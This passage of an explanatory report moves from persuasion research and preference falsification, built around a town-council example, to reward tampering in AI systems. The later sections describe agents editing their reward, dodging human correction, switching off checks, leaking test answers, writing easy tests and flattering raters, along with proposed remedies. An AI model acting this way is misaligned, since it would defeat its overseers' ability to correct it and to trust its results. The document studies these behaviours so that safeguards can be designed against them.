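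Besides schooling, governments can reduce consumption through bans and taxes. Zwarthoed argues that bans are costly to enforce and that people tend to return to their old behaviour once a tax disappears, while a frugal person needs less pressure. The council gets the same advantage from leaflets whose effect lasts.

One objection is that people with frugal ideals may still spend freely when they walk into a shopping centre. Zwarthoed replies that schools should choose methods that build firm habits. Another objection is that other people's consumption partly offsets the savings. If frugal drivers buy 100 litres less fuel, the price falls, and other people might buy 40 litres more, leaving only 60 litres in the ground. Zwarthoed welcomes the part that goes to poorer buyers but accepts that less is left for future generations.

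These arguments make a philosophical case for frugality lessons but don't establish how well the lessons work. The Chinese reform gives reason for doubt, since the government controlled the textbooks and the exams and still failed to make students greener. But the government was also trying to promote growth, and a school that taught frugality consistently might do better.

### AI systems told to persuade

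Researchers can test persuasion by AI much faster than a curriculum. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI system instructed to argue for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group chats about something unrelated.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is the largest comparison of AI with human experts, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Ordinary members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. AI systems moved it by about 13. After the debaters studied the AI system that had beaten them, they moved opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically reliable improvement.

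The AI systems' advantage over the coached debaters seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. Facts also mattered in the experiments on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026). An AI system that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by about 12 points, roughly as much as one told to persuade. A system told to persuade without evidence did much worse.

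So AI persuasion looks mainly like the first route, in which people change their minds about a policy because they have heard new claims about it, which need not be true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and that participants mostly could not tell when a partner was making things up.

Most of the effect of a persuasive conversation fades. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month. *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an article in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard, describes experiments with voters in which about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, after a median of 10 months, the effect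 of AI had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Almost nine tenths of the effect of the Indian classes remained after two years. The classes took about 20 hours, compared with 14 minutes for a typical AI conversation, and reached people at an age when opinions are still forming.

Getting people to listen may be harder than convincing them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Schools can require attendance and researchers can pay participants, but a chatbot has to wait for someone to bring up the subject.

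Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more natural conditions by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. The small covert effect is not surprising if users seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy. The researchers conclude that experiments in which people must hear an argument probably overstate the danger to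 democracies.

Events outside the laboratory fit that conclusion so far. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use very persuasive systems, but sees no evidence that they have had much effect. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

A planner whom people distrust would be somewhat less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short warning that the system was biased against their party reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 per cent, partly because people argued back more.

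Persuasion may also change what people think without changing what they do. In Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment, each participant received £1 and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that a method that is good at changing attitudes may be poor at producing action.

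### What a planner would get for its money

These results allow a more realistic example than the council's perfect leaflets. Suppose approaching a household costs *a*, and a share *s* of the households approached stop wanting a garden. Each success then costs *a*/*s*. A garden costs 8, so persuasion costs less than providing a garden when *a* is below 8*s*. The table applies this rule to the 70 households that want a garden, assuming that people stop wanting gardens as readily as they changed their minds in the studies.

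| Method | Share won over | Households won over, out of 70 | Highest cost per approach worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert chatbot, eight weeks | 1% | 1 | 0.08 |
| Chinese textbooks, median question | 8% | 6 | 0.64 |
| Indian classes | 16% | 11 | 1.28 |
| One open AI conversation | 21% | 15 | 1.68 |

None of these methods would pay for itself at £3 per household, the cost of the leaflets. But if a garden costs £8,000, the limit for the covert chatbot is £80 per household, and running it for eight weeks could well cost less than that. The council would then use the chatbot, persuade one household and spend nearly all its budget on gardens.

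The open conversation looks best only at first. If its effect faded as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 2 of the 15 households would still be content without a garden ten months later. To keep reported satisfaction high, the council would have to keep talking to the others or run its satisfaction survey in the week after the conversations.

Persuasion would be less useful to planners who care about how strongly people want things. The council's highest score came from making people passionate about paving. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports experiments in which AI systems tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The systems reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that the systems could increase it. This suggests that persuasion can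 weaken enthusiasm more easily than it can strengthen it, although confidence in a political opinion is not the same as the strength of a desire.

Some evidence suggests that AI can bring people's views closer together, which would help a council deciding how to use a single plot of land. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with representative American samples, on the war in Ukraine and on immigration. In the first, AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. People whose views have moved closer may still not be content with the same decision. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that messages from AI could moderate people's attitudes on an issue but had weaker and inconsistent effects on how people treated their political opponents.

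Most of this research measures whether people moved towards a particular view on one issue, and rarely whether they became easier to satisfy. A person can adopt the intended view and become harder to satisfy, as some of the girls in Haryana may have done. A household that stopped wanting a garden would count as a success in most of the existing studies, even if it started wanting a swimming pool instead. To find out whether people became easier to satisfy, researchers would have to offer the leaflets to randomly chosen households, leave everybody's gardens as they were, and then ask people how content they were with what they had, what else they now wanted and what it would cost to provide.

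## Social norms and the gap between stated and private preferences

The council can also raise its score without changing anybody's mind. Suppose it replaces its postal satisfaction survey with a show of hands at a public meeting, in a town where people look down on neighbours who complain about having no garden. Some of the 70 households that want one will keep their hands down. They want a garden as much as ever and would say so in a secret ballot, but the council counts them as content.

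The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for stating, under social pressure, a preference one does not hold. *Review of Timur Kuran, Private Truths, Public Lies* (Rasmusen, 1996) describes the version in Kuran's 1995 book, in which a person deciding what to say weighs the value of the outcome itself, the effect of the answer on their reputation, and the value of speaking sincerely.

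Suppose a woman at the meeting values a garden at 50. Raising her hand has a 1 in 100 chance of changing the council's decision, so it is worth 0.5 to her for the garden's sake. Being honest is worth another 4, but she would lose 6 in her neighbours' goodwill. Since 4.5 is less than 6, she keeps her hand down. In a secret ballot she would lose no goodwill, so she votes for gardens. She would also speak up at a meeting of ten people, where a 1 in 10 chance of deciding the matter is worth 5, which together with the 4 for honesty outweighs the lost goodwill.

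Rasmusen objects that many people gain nothing from expressing themselves, and that someone who hopes to sway a small group may exaggerate their view instead of hiding it. In a large society, though, one person has very little influence on the outcome, so Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, leaves that influence out and has people weigh only reputation against sincerity.

### How one person can hold up the rest

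Speaking up usually carries a smaller social penalty when others have already done it. Suppose ten people who all want gardens are at the meeting. The first to say so loses 10 units of goodwill, and each later speaker loses 1 unit less than the one before. Someone who values honesty at 4 units has a threshold of six, meaning they will speak once six others have, because the loss has by then fallen to 4.

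If the ten people value honesty at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, their thresholds run from 0 to 9. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to speak, and so on until all ten have spoken. Now suppose the second person values honesty at 8 instead of 9, which raises their threshold from 1 to 2. Nobody is willing to speak after the first person, so the council hears only one complaint. In both cases, all ten people would vote for gardens in a secret ballot.

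The example is a small version of one in Granovetter (1978), *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, about 100 people in a square where a riot might start. With thresholds from 0 to 99, everybody riots. After the same change to one person, one rioter breaks a window and the rest look on. Granovetter, a sociologist, noted that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens, though the two are almost identical.

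Real people don't always act exactly at their thresholds, so a stalled protest is less stable than it looks. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) simulated crowds whose members occasionally act too early or hold back too long. With an average error rate of about 3 per cent, the outcome depended much less on one person's threshold. At the council's meeting, one of the two people with threshold 2 might lose their temper and speak second, and then everybody else would follow.

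Kuran used this mechanism to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fell, the CIA judged his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive the unrest. Opponents of the Shah had hidden their views from one another as well as from the police. In one of Kuran's worked examples, a fifth of the public privately favours the opposition's full programme, but nobody says so. If people came to expect more than 15 per cent of the public to side with the opposition, everybody would end up siding with it. *Now out of Never* (1991) later applied the same argument to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe.

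Unanimous support for an opposition can be as false as unanimous support for a ruling party. Many of the Shah's supporters changed sides as his defeat came to look likely, and some of them presumably still preferred him. This makes the theory hard to test on past revolutions, because afterward almost everyone has a reason to say they always opposed the old regime. Researchers need to measure what people want while they are still under pressure to hide it.

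### Correcting what people believe about each other

Husbands in Saudi Arabia commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) gathered 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest guess, and about three quarters guessed too low.

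The researchers showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service for women. Of the men who had not seen the figure, 23 per cent chose the service. Seeing the figure raised that share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three quarters of them. Among wives of men who had not seen the figure, 6 per cent had applied for a job outside the home and 1 per cent had been to an interview. The correction raised these shares by 10 and 5 percentage points. Wives of men who had seen the figure were also more likely to have a job outside the home, but this difference was small enough to be chance.

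In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work, either telephoning from home or interviewing people in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Some of the women first learned that most young married men supported women working outside the home. Only 18 per cent of the other women chose the malls, and the share was 15 percentage points higher among those given this information.

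An official who inferred these men's views from their behaviour would have been badly wrong. In a national survey by the same researchers, 82 per cent of young married men thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but only 4 per cent had a wife who did. Part of that gap is not due to norms, since a man can think women should be allowed to work and still prefer that his own wife did not. A later survey of students in Riyadh, *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, largely confirmed that people underestimate support for women working, but it found markedly different patterns on questions about the effect on the family.

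People seem to make similar mistakes about climate policy. Peter Andre and colleagues reported in 2024 on a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income to fight global warming, but on average people guessed that only 43 per cent of others in their country would. Gregg Sparkman and colleagues found in 2022 that between 66 and 80 per cent of people in the United States supported various major climate policies, while the average guess was between 37 and 43 per cent.

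Such gaps could instead arise because people exaggerate their own generosity to the interviewer but guess quite accurately how much others would give. Bursztyn and colleagues faced the same doubt about the Saudi men in their study, and checked it by asking the question in a way that hid each man's answer.

### Asking indirectly

The method they used is a list experiment. Researchers give half the respondents a list of, say, three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus the sensitive statement. Because researchers assign the lists at random, the difference between the two averages estimates the share who agree with the sensitive statement:

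share who agree = average count with the longer list − average count with the shorter list.

In the Saudi national survey, this method gave 80 per cent support for women working outside the home, against 82 per cent for the direct question. The men had apparently answered the anonymous survey truthfully, even if they kept quiet among their neighbours.

Political scientists have used the method most often to find out whether people living under authoritarian rulers really support those rulers. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, describe a Russian survey from January 2015. Respondents who saw three politicians' names supported 1.11 of them on average, and those who saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin's supported 1.92. The difference implies 81 per cent support for Putin. When asked directly, 86 per cent said they supported him, so few people seemed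 to be lying.

By June 2021 the gap had grown. When asked directly, 69 per cent of respondents said they supported Putin, while estimates from two different lists were 46 and 48 per cent. It is more likely that people undercount when a list gets longer, which makes anyone added to it look less popular, than that they were hiding their views out of fear. Frye and colleagues also tried the method on Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader who died in 1982. His support dropped just as far, from 61 per cent to 39, although Russians had no obvious reason to fake enthusiasm for him.

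In June 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Putin's support was 21 points lower when measured with one kind of list than with the direct question, and 29 points lower with another. For Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, the gaps were 14 and 31 points. Subtracting Castro's gaps from Putin's leaves 7 points of possible falsification by the first method and minus 2 by the second. Frye and colleagues tentatively conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated.

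Their results also cast doubt on the widely reported finding that many Russians were hiding their views on the war. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) drew that conclusion from a list experiment in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*. According to early figures reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL, 68 per cent supported the war when asked directly, compared with 53 per cent in the list experiment. Some people may well have been afraid to answer honestly, but undercounting alone could produce a 15-point gap.

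List experiments that undercount support can also hide preference falsification. In February 2021, just after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's arrest, 20 per cent of respondents said they supported him when asked directly, and two list experiments gave estimates of 21 and 15 per cent. If list experiments understate support for all politicians, Navalny probably had more supporters than would admit it.

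### When people come to mean it

A norm that at first affects only what people say may eventually change what they privately want. Someone who has spent twenty years not complaining about the lack of a garden, for example, may stop wanting one. East Germans' views on redistribution lasted for decades after the end of the state that had encouraged them.

People may also follow others sincerely, without hiding a different preference. Rasmusen gives the example of diners in a Korean restaurant who let one person choose the dishes because they trust that person's judgment more than their own. Kuran's theory barely covers such people, because in *Sparks and prairie fires* he takes private preferences as given.

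*Endogenous Popularity* (Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this happens with support for a ruler. In four Russian surveys in 2020 and 2021, the researchers told some respondents, truthfully, that many Russians supported Putin but that his approval was lower than in recent years. This reduced stated support for him by 6 to 11 points. Describing the same approval rating as a strong and stable majority had no reliable effect, perhaps because most people already assumed he was popular.

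In the largest survey, the researchers combined this with a list experiment and found a similar drop. Undercounting should affect everyone who sees the longer list about equally, whatever they have read about Putin's ratings, so it cannot easily explain the drop. Some Russians therefore seem to have privately liked Putin less after learning that others did. A ruler whose support depends on how popular people think he is has a reason to hide bad polls even if nobody is afraid of him.

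Researchers can tell these cases apart by lowering people's estimate of how popular a view is and then comparing what they say publicly with what they say privately.

| Why people had supported the view | Open support afterwards | Secret support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They feared disapproval | Falls | Stays the same |
| They sincerely followed others | Falls | Falls |
| They had made the norm their own | Stays the same | Stays the same |

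Buckley and colleagues point out that most people are probably a mixture. Few studies have measured both columns. Bursztyn and colleagues asked for private opinions only before correcting the men's beliefs. The correction worked about as well among men who already supported women working, which suggests it mostly freed men to act on views they already held.

The results for the 65 men who had opposed women working are harder to interpret. About 11 per cent of them signed up their wives without the correction and about 22 per cent with it, though with so few men the difference could be chance. If the effect is real, some of them may have changed their minds. Others may still have opposed women working but signed up their wives because they now thought their neighbours would disapprove if they didn't. In that case, the correction shifted social pressure from the majority who supported women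 working to the minority who opposed it.

### What silence does to the score

Suppose disapproval keeps 60 of the 70 households that want gardens from complaining. The council receives 10 complaints, spends 80 of its budget of 210 on 10 gardens, and reports that all 100 households are content. Only 40 are: the 30 that never wanted a garden and the 10 that got one. Without the disapproval, the council would have used the remaining 130 to build 16 more gardens, and 56 households would have been content.

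With a secret ballot, the council would gain nothing from households staying silent, but it would still gain as much from its leaflets, because a household that has sincerely stopped wanting a garden would say so in secret too. The council would also keep what it gains from norms that people come to share. If 15 of the 60 silent households eventually lose interest in gardens, a secret ballot would remove only 45 of the 60 points that the council gained from the show of hands.

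The council might want the secret figures for its own protection. A consensus that depends on people keeping quiet can disappear in one meeting, and their silence misleads the planner as well as everyone else, as it misled the Shah. A ruler could therefore poll in secret for his own information and still publish the results of the open vote.

Anonymity limits what even a planner who wants to do better by people can learn. The list experiments on Putin had margins of error of around 10 points either way with samples of about 1,600, so a small town could learn very little from one. List experiments also estimate only how many people hold a view. A council that learned from one that 70 households wanted gardens would not know which households they were, and a household would have to ask for a garden to get one.

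## Reward tampering: influencing the standard one is judged by

A council that counts raised hands instead of ballots, or talks people out of wanting gardens, improves its score by changing what produces the score. AI researchers study the same problem in systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) consider the whole process that determines the reward, including the reward function, the sensors or records that supply its information, and usually some way for people to correct the function. Reward tampering means inappropriately influencing this process instead of doing the intended task.

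A system can also earn undeserved reward by exploiting a badly written reward function. Suppose the council's score counts every household with "a planted outdoor space", and the council hangs a window box on every house. The council has exploited the wording without changing the survey or what the residents want. If it instead got the wording changed so that a view of a tree counted, that would be reward tampering.

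Whether a system's influence on its standard is inappropriate depends on what the designers had in mind. Designers assume, for example, that the system will not edit its own reward function or avoid people who would correct it, and tampering breaks one of these assumptions. A mathematical description of the system's behaviour is therefore not enough to identify tampering, because someone also has to specify which part of the world is meant to be the standard.

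### Functions, inputs and feedback

The most direct method is to change the reward function itself. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular series of moves, so a capable system could use the bug to set its own score. A system can instead give the reward function false inputs. In one of Everitt and colleagues' hypothetical cases, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to have arrived, and it stops driving.

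In feedback tampering, an agent influences the human judgments from which its reward function is learned. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent on a small grid that is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area and leave the rocks. Its first reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead. A human user will correct the mistake if the agent walks past, but the agent can avoid the user. It can also step on squares that switch the reward for a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. The highest-scoring plan is to set both rewards to +1 and deliver everything. With one diamond and two rocks, this earns 3 points, but by the designers' standard it is worth 1 − 2 = −1.

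The categories are not entirely tidy, since Everitt and colleagues exclude the exploitation of bad reward functions from reward tampering but also describe false inputs as a variety of it. For the council, a show of hands is closest to tampering with inputs because it changes the record but not what people want. Leaflets are closer to feedback tampering because they change the judgments themselves.

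AI systems already do some of this. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites studies in which AI agents switched off checks on their work, leaked the answers to tests or falsified intermediate results. In a small experiment in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), all 20 training runs solved a task when the agents could not reset their own reward signal, but only 4 of 20 did when they could. By the end of training, the agents used the reset less often than they would have by acting at random, so they had not become fixated on it.

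A language model can also skew the record of people's preferences without changing what they want. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied models whose better answers also tended to carry a bias, such as praise for a particular brand. Raters chose these answers for their quality, and training on those choices increased both the quality and the bias.

### Following the arrows

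Researchers draw a causal influence diagram to check whether a system could gain by tampering. *Math for AI safety* (2026) defines it as a network of causes and effects that also marks the agent's decisions and the values the agent is scored on. Each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly affects.

An agent has an instrumental goal of causing something if it can cause it and doing so would raise its reward. For this to be possible, a chain of arrows must lead from the agent's decision to the thing, and another from the thing to the reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, proved that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a path of the form

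decision → … → thing influenced → … → reward.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how much a person should eat. The system's objective is the person's fitness, and it bases its advice on the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, the advice does not affect the step count, so the system has no incentive to change the count, even though its advice depends on it.

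For the council, the decision is how to spend its 210 and the reward is the satisfaction score. Two paths connect them:

spending → gardens → score

spending → what residents want afterwards → score

Residents' original wants also affect the score, because they influence what residents want later. But the council cannot change the past, so no arrow leads from its spending to those original wants. It therefore cannot have a goal of changing them, though it can have a goal of changing what residents want afterwards. *Agent Incentives* finds the same structure in a system that recommends posts, where a path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks. Such a system might stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict.

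An arrow means only that one thing may affect another, so a path does not prove that the agent will gain by using it. The formal definition of the incentive takes the agent's best plan and asks whether its score would differ if one thing alone were as another decision would have left it. In symbols, there is an incentive to control X if

E[*U* with X as under decision *d*] ≠ E[*U*],

where *U* is the score and E its expected value. The council's best plan is to send leaflets, which leaves all 100 households satisfied. If it spent the money in the same way but residents kept their original wants, only 30 would be satisfied. The two scores differ, so the council has an incentive to control what people want.

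The definition also covers the richer council with a budget of 560, which can build all 70 gardens. If those 70 households came to prefer no garden, its score would fall from 100 to 30. So its score depends on what they want, but it has no need to change their preferences. An influence incentive is narrower, because it requires every best plan to change people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams do not show how strong an incentive is. The diagrams also do not show motives, since a council might send the leaflets just to use up its printing budget. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes incentives from intentions, which concern the reasons an agent chose its policy.

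The test is most useful when it finds no path, because then the agent cannot have the goal of influencing the standard, however capable it is. This holds only if the diagram is right, since a missing arrow could complete a path. Even so, the test lets designers aim for an objective with no path through the standard.

### Removing the path

One remedy is to judge plans by the reward function in force when the agent chooses. An ordinary agent adds up the rewards R(*S*ₜ; θₜ), where *S*ₜ is the state of the world at time *t* and θₜ is the version of the reward function in force at that time. The redesigned agent, choosing at time *k*, adds up R(*S*ₜ; θₖ) instead, so later versions do not count. A council that judged its plans by what residents want today would build gardens instead of sending leaflets. *Agent Incentives* similarly proposes rewarding a recommender system for the clicks that a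 separate model predicts the original user would make.

This leaves open how the agent plans for changes to its reward function. If it expects a corrected reward function to guide its later actions, it has a reason to prevent the correction. On the grid, such an agent avoids the user and collects rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent loses this reason if it plans as though its current reward function would guide all its later actions. It then neither avoids the user nor seeks to change the reward function, so it gets corrected and collects diamonds. Similarly, a council of the first type might oppose a school gardening course because the course would change what the next council has to provide, while a council of the second type would leave the course alone.

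Another approach is to have the agent learn from feedback that its actions cannot distort. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are, and so may learn to make the user easier to satisfy. In the paper's method, the agent picks two actions independently, carries out one, and asks for feedback on the other. It learns only from that feedback.

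Suppose a user would rate helping at 1 and flattery at 0, but flattery puts them in a good mood, which adds 10 to their next rating, whatever action they are rating. A system that asks the user to rate the action it has just taken gets 1 for helping and 10 for flattery, so it learns to flatter. If the system instead takes each action half the time and asks the user to rate an action chosen independently of the one it took, the good mood adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. Helping then correctly ranks above flattery, with an average of 6 against 5.

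The method depends on the distortion being the same for every question. If flattery made the user fonder of flattery, adding 10 only to ratings of flattery, those ratings would average 5, compared with 1 for helping. In a simulated 3D world, Uesato and colleagues' method kept systems from tampering while they still did their task well. But it addresses a person who has become more generous with ratings in general, whereas the council's leaflets change what people think of gardens specifically.

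In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address multi-step tampering. They had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program, which had to pass those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Their alternative trains each step only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The program's later success then no longer rewards the model for writing easy tests, though the model could still gain by misleading the overseer about them.

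Designers can also tell the agent to ignore some of its effects when it compares plans. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate" parts of the world, which are easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as people's political beliefs. The designers choose a default action and forecast how the delicate part would develop under it. They then score every plan as though that forecast had come true:

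score of plan *a* = *U*(*a*, Z under the default),

where Z is the delicate part. If the council's default is to do nothing, and five households would lose interest in gardens anyway, the forecast is that 65 will want one. Leaflets then score 35, because only the 35 households forecast to be content without a garden count as satisfied, and 26 gardens score 61. Unlike a rule that fixes today's wants, this one allows for changes the council did not cause. Several earlier designs, including Uesato and colleagues' method, turn out to be special cases with different defaults.

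Their simplest test has an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent that treats the person's position as delicate takes the long path, because it scores every plan as if the person were still standing there. If the person falls in by accident, this second agent takes the short path.

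Removing the incentive does not prevent accidental influence. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition they call stability, meaning that side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. In their simulation of a recommendation system, removing the incentive slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it. The council's 26 new gardens might likewise make the 30 contented households want gardens too, and a council with this objective would have no reason to consider this.

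### When learning a goal means choosing it

All these designs need a standard that the agent does not control. That is harder to arrange when the agent is still learning its goal, like the child who can pick a career by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call the child's learning process riggable because the child's actions change, on average, which goal it learns. A process is uninfluenceable, which is stricter than being unriggable, if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change. The agent's actions can then reveal the goal but not alter it.

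If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, whichever parent the child asks. If each parent is independently as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the process is not riggable, because the odds are even with either parent. The child can still influence it, because when the parents would disagree, the choice of parent determines the career.

A rigging agent may even accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose the child knows what each parent will say, and loses 1 point by asking the mother, whichever career the child enters.

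| | Reward as a banker | Reward as a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the mother, who says "banker" | 9 | 0 |
| Asks the father, who says "doctor" | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either standard, but the child asks the mother because that leads to a reward of 9 as a banker, while asking the father leads to a reward of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its reward functions would make the best-scoring agent accept a sure loss like this one.

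The council could do the same. Suppose the noise of the leaflet vans upsets five of the 30 households that never wanted a garden. Doing nothing would satisfy 30 households by their original wants and all 100 by the wants the leaflets produce. Sending the vans would satisfy 25 and 95. Sending them is worse by both standards, but the council's reported score rises from 30, measured by the original wants, to 95, measured by the new ones.

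Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to give the agent the goal it would have learned under some fixed policy. In their example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot influence its goal. If it is told to maximise whatever reward the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. Under the remedy, the agent maximises whatever reward the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. It can still write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so.

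They tested this on a grid where an agent could walk to some money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An ordinary agent took its goal from the first parent it asked, and had an even mixture of the two goals if it asked neither. A counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would have said. The table shows their average rewards when the mother's answer is taken as correct.

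| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent, by its own goal | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The ordinary agent did worst by the mother's standard when it knew that both parents would say "doctor". It asked neither and went directly to the money, which was worth half of 10 under its mixed goal. An official who doesn't commission a survey because they expect an unwelcome result behaves in much the same way.

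The remedy has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues note that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the fixed policy.

### Where people differ from programs

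The comparison with society works well for incentives but less well for remedies. If a planner's decisions can affect the standard used to score it, the planner may gain by changing that standard, whether it is a line of code or the opinions of a town.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommendation system that changes its users is not tampering with its reward function. The reward function is a fixed rule that turns clicks into numbers, and the users are part of the world in which the system acts. Everitt and colleagues had offered influence on social media users' emotions as a possible present-day case of reward tampering. The distinction matters because several of Everitt and colleagues' remedies assume that the true standard does not itself affect events. Users' interests do affect events because they determine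 what users click, and the system needs a record of those clicks to learn.

Kasirzadeh and Evans think that judging recommendations by a model of the user's initial preferences could work in principle. But designers would need to know how those preferences would have changed without the system. Otherwise, someone who develops an interest in politics would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

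The agent on the grid also has a correct goal, diamonds, which its designers can use to recognise a corrupted reward function. Overwriting that function teaches the agent nothing about diamonds. There is no record of what a resident ought to want. A household that stops wanting a garden after learning how much upkeep it takes, by contrast with the agent, has changed its standard for judging the council because it learned something, and probably for the better.

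The mathematics may be the same whether a change in preferences is good or bad. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings, each counted as he gives it, will convert him if it has more than two chances to show him something. The same numbers could describe a child who hates the first piano lesson and comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure alone may not settle which preferences should count.

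Changed preferences are also harder to undo. Designers who find an altered reward function can restore the old version from a backup, but a council that regretted its leaflets would have to persuade 70 households to want gardens again, and some might by then have good reasons to refuse.

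## What AI systems trained on user feedback do to their users' preferences

Suppose a video app is scored by viewing time. It starts recommending cycling videos to a man who used to watch cooking videos, and six months later he watches cycling for two hours a night. Someone who accuses the app of manipulating him is claiming that its recommendations changed his preferences and that this change raised its score. They are also claiming that the app recommended cycling videos because of that gain, and would have recommended something else if his tastes could not change.

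Some of these claims can be true when others are false. He might come to love cycling and watch less because he is out on his bike. Or his new taste might happen to raise his viewing time, even though the app picks each video only for its chance of an immediate click. The theory of tampering incentives explains when a system could gain by changing people, but it doesn't show whether any system in use does so.

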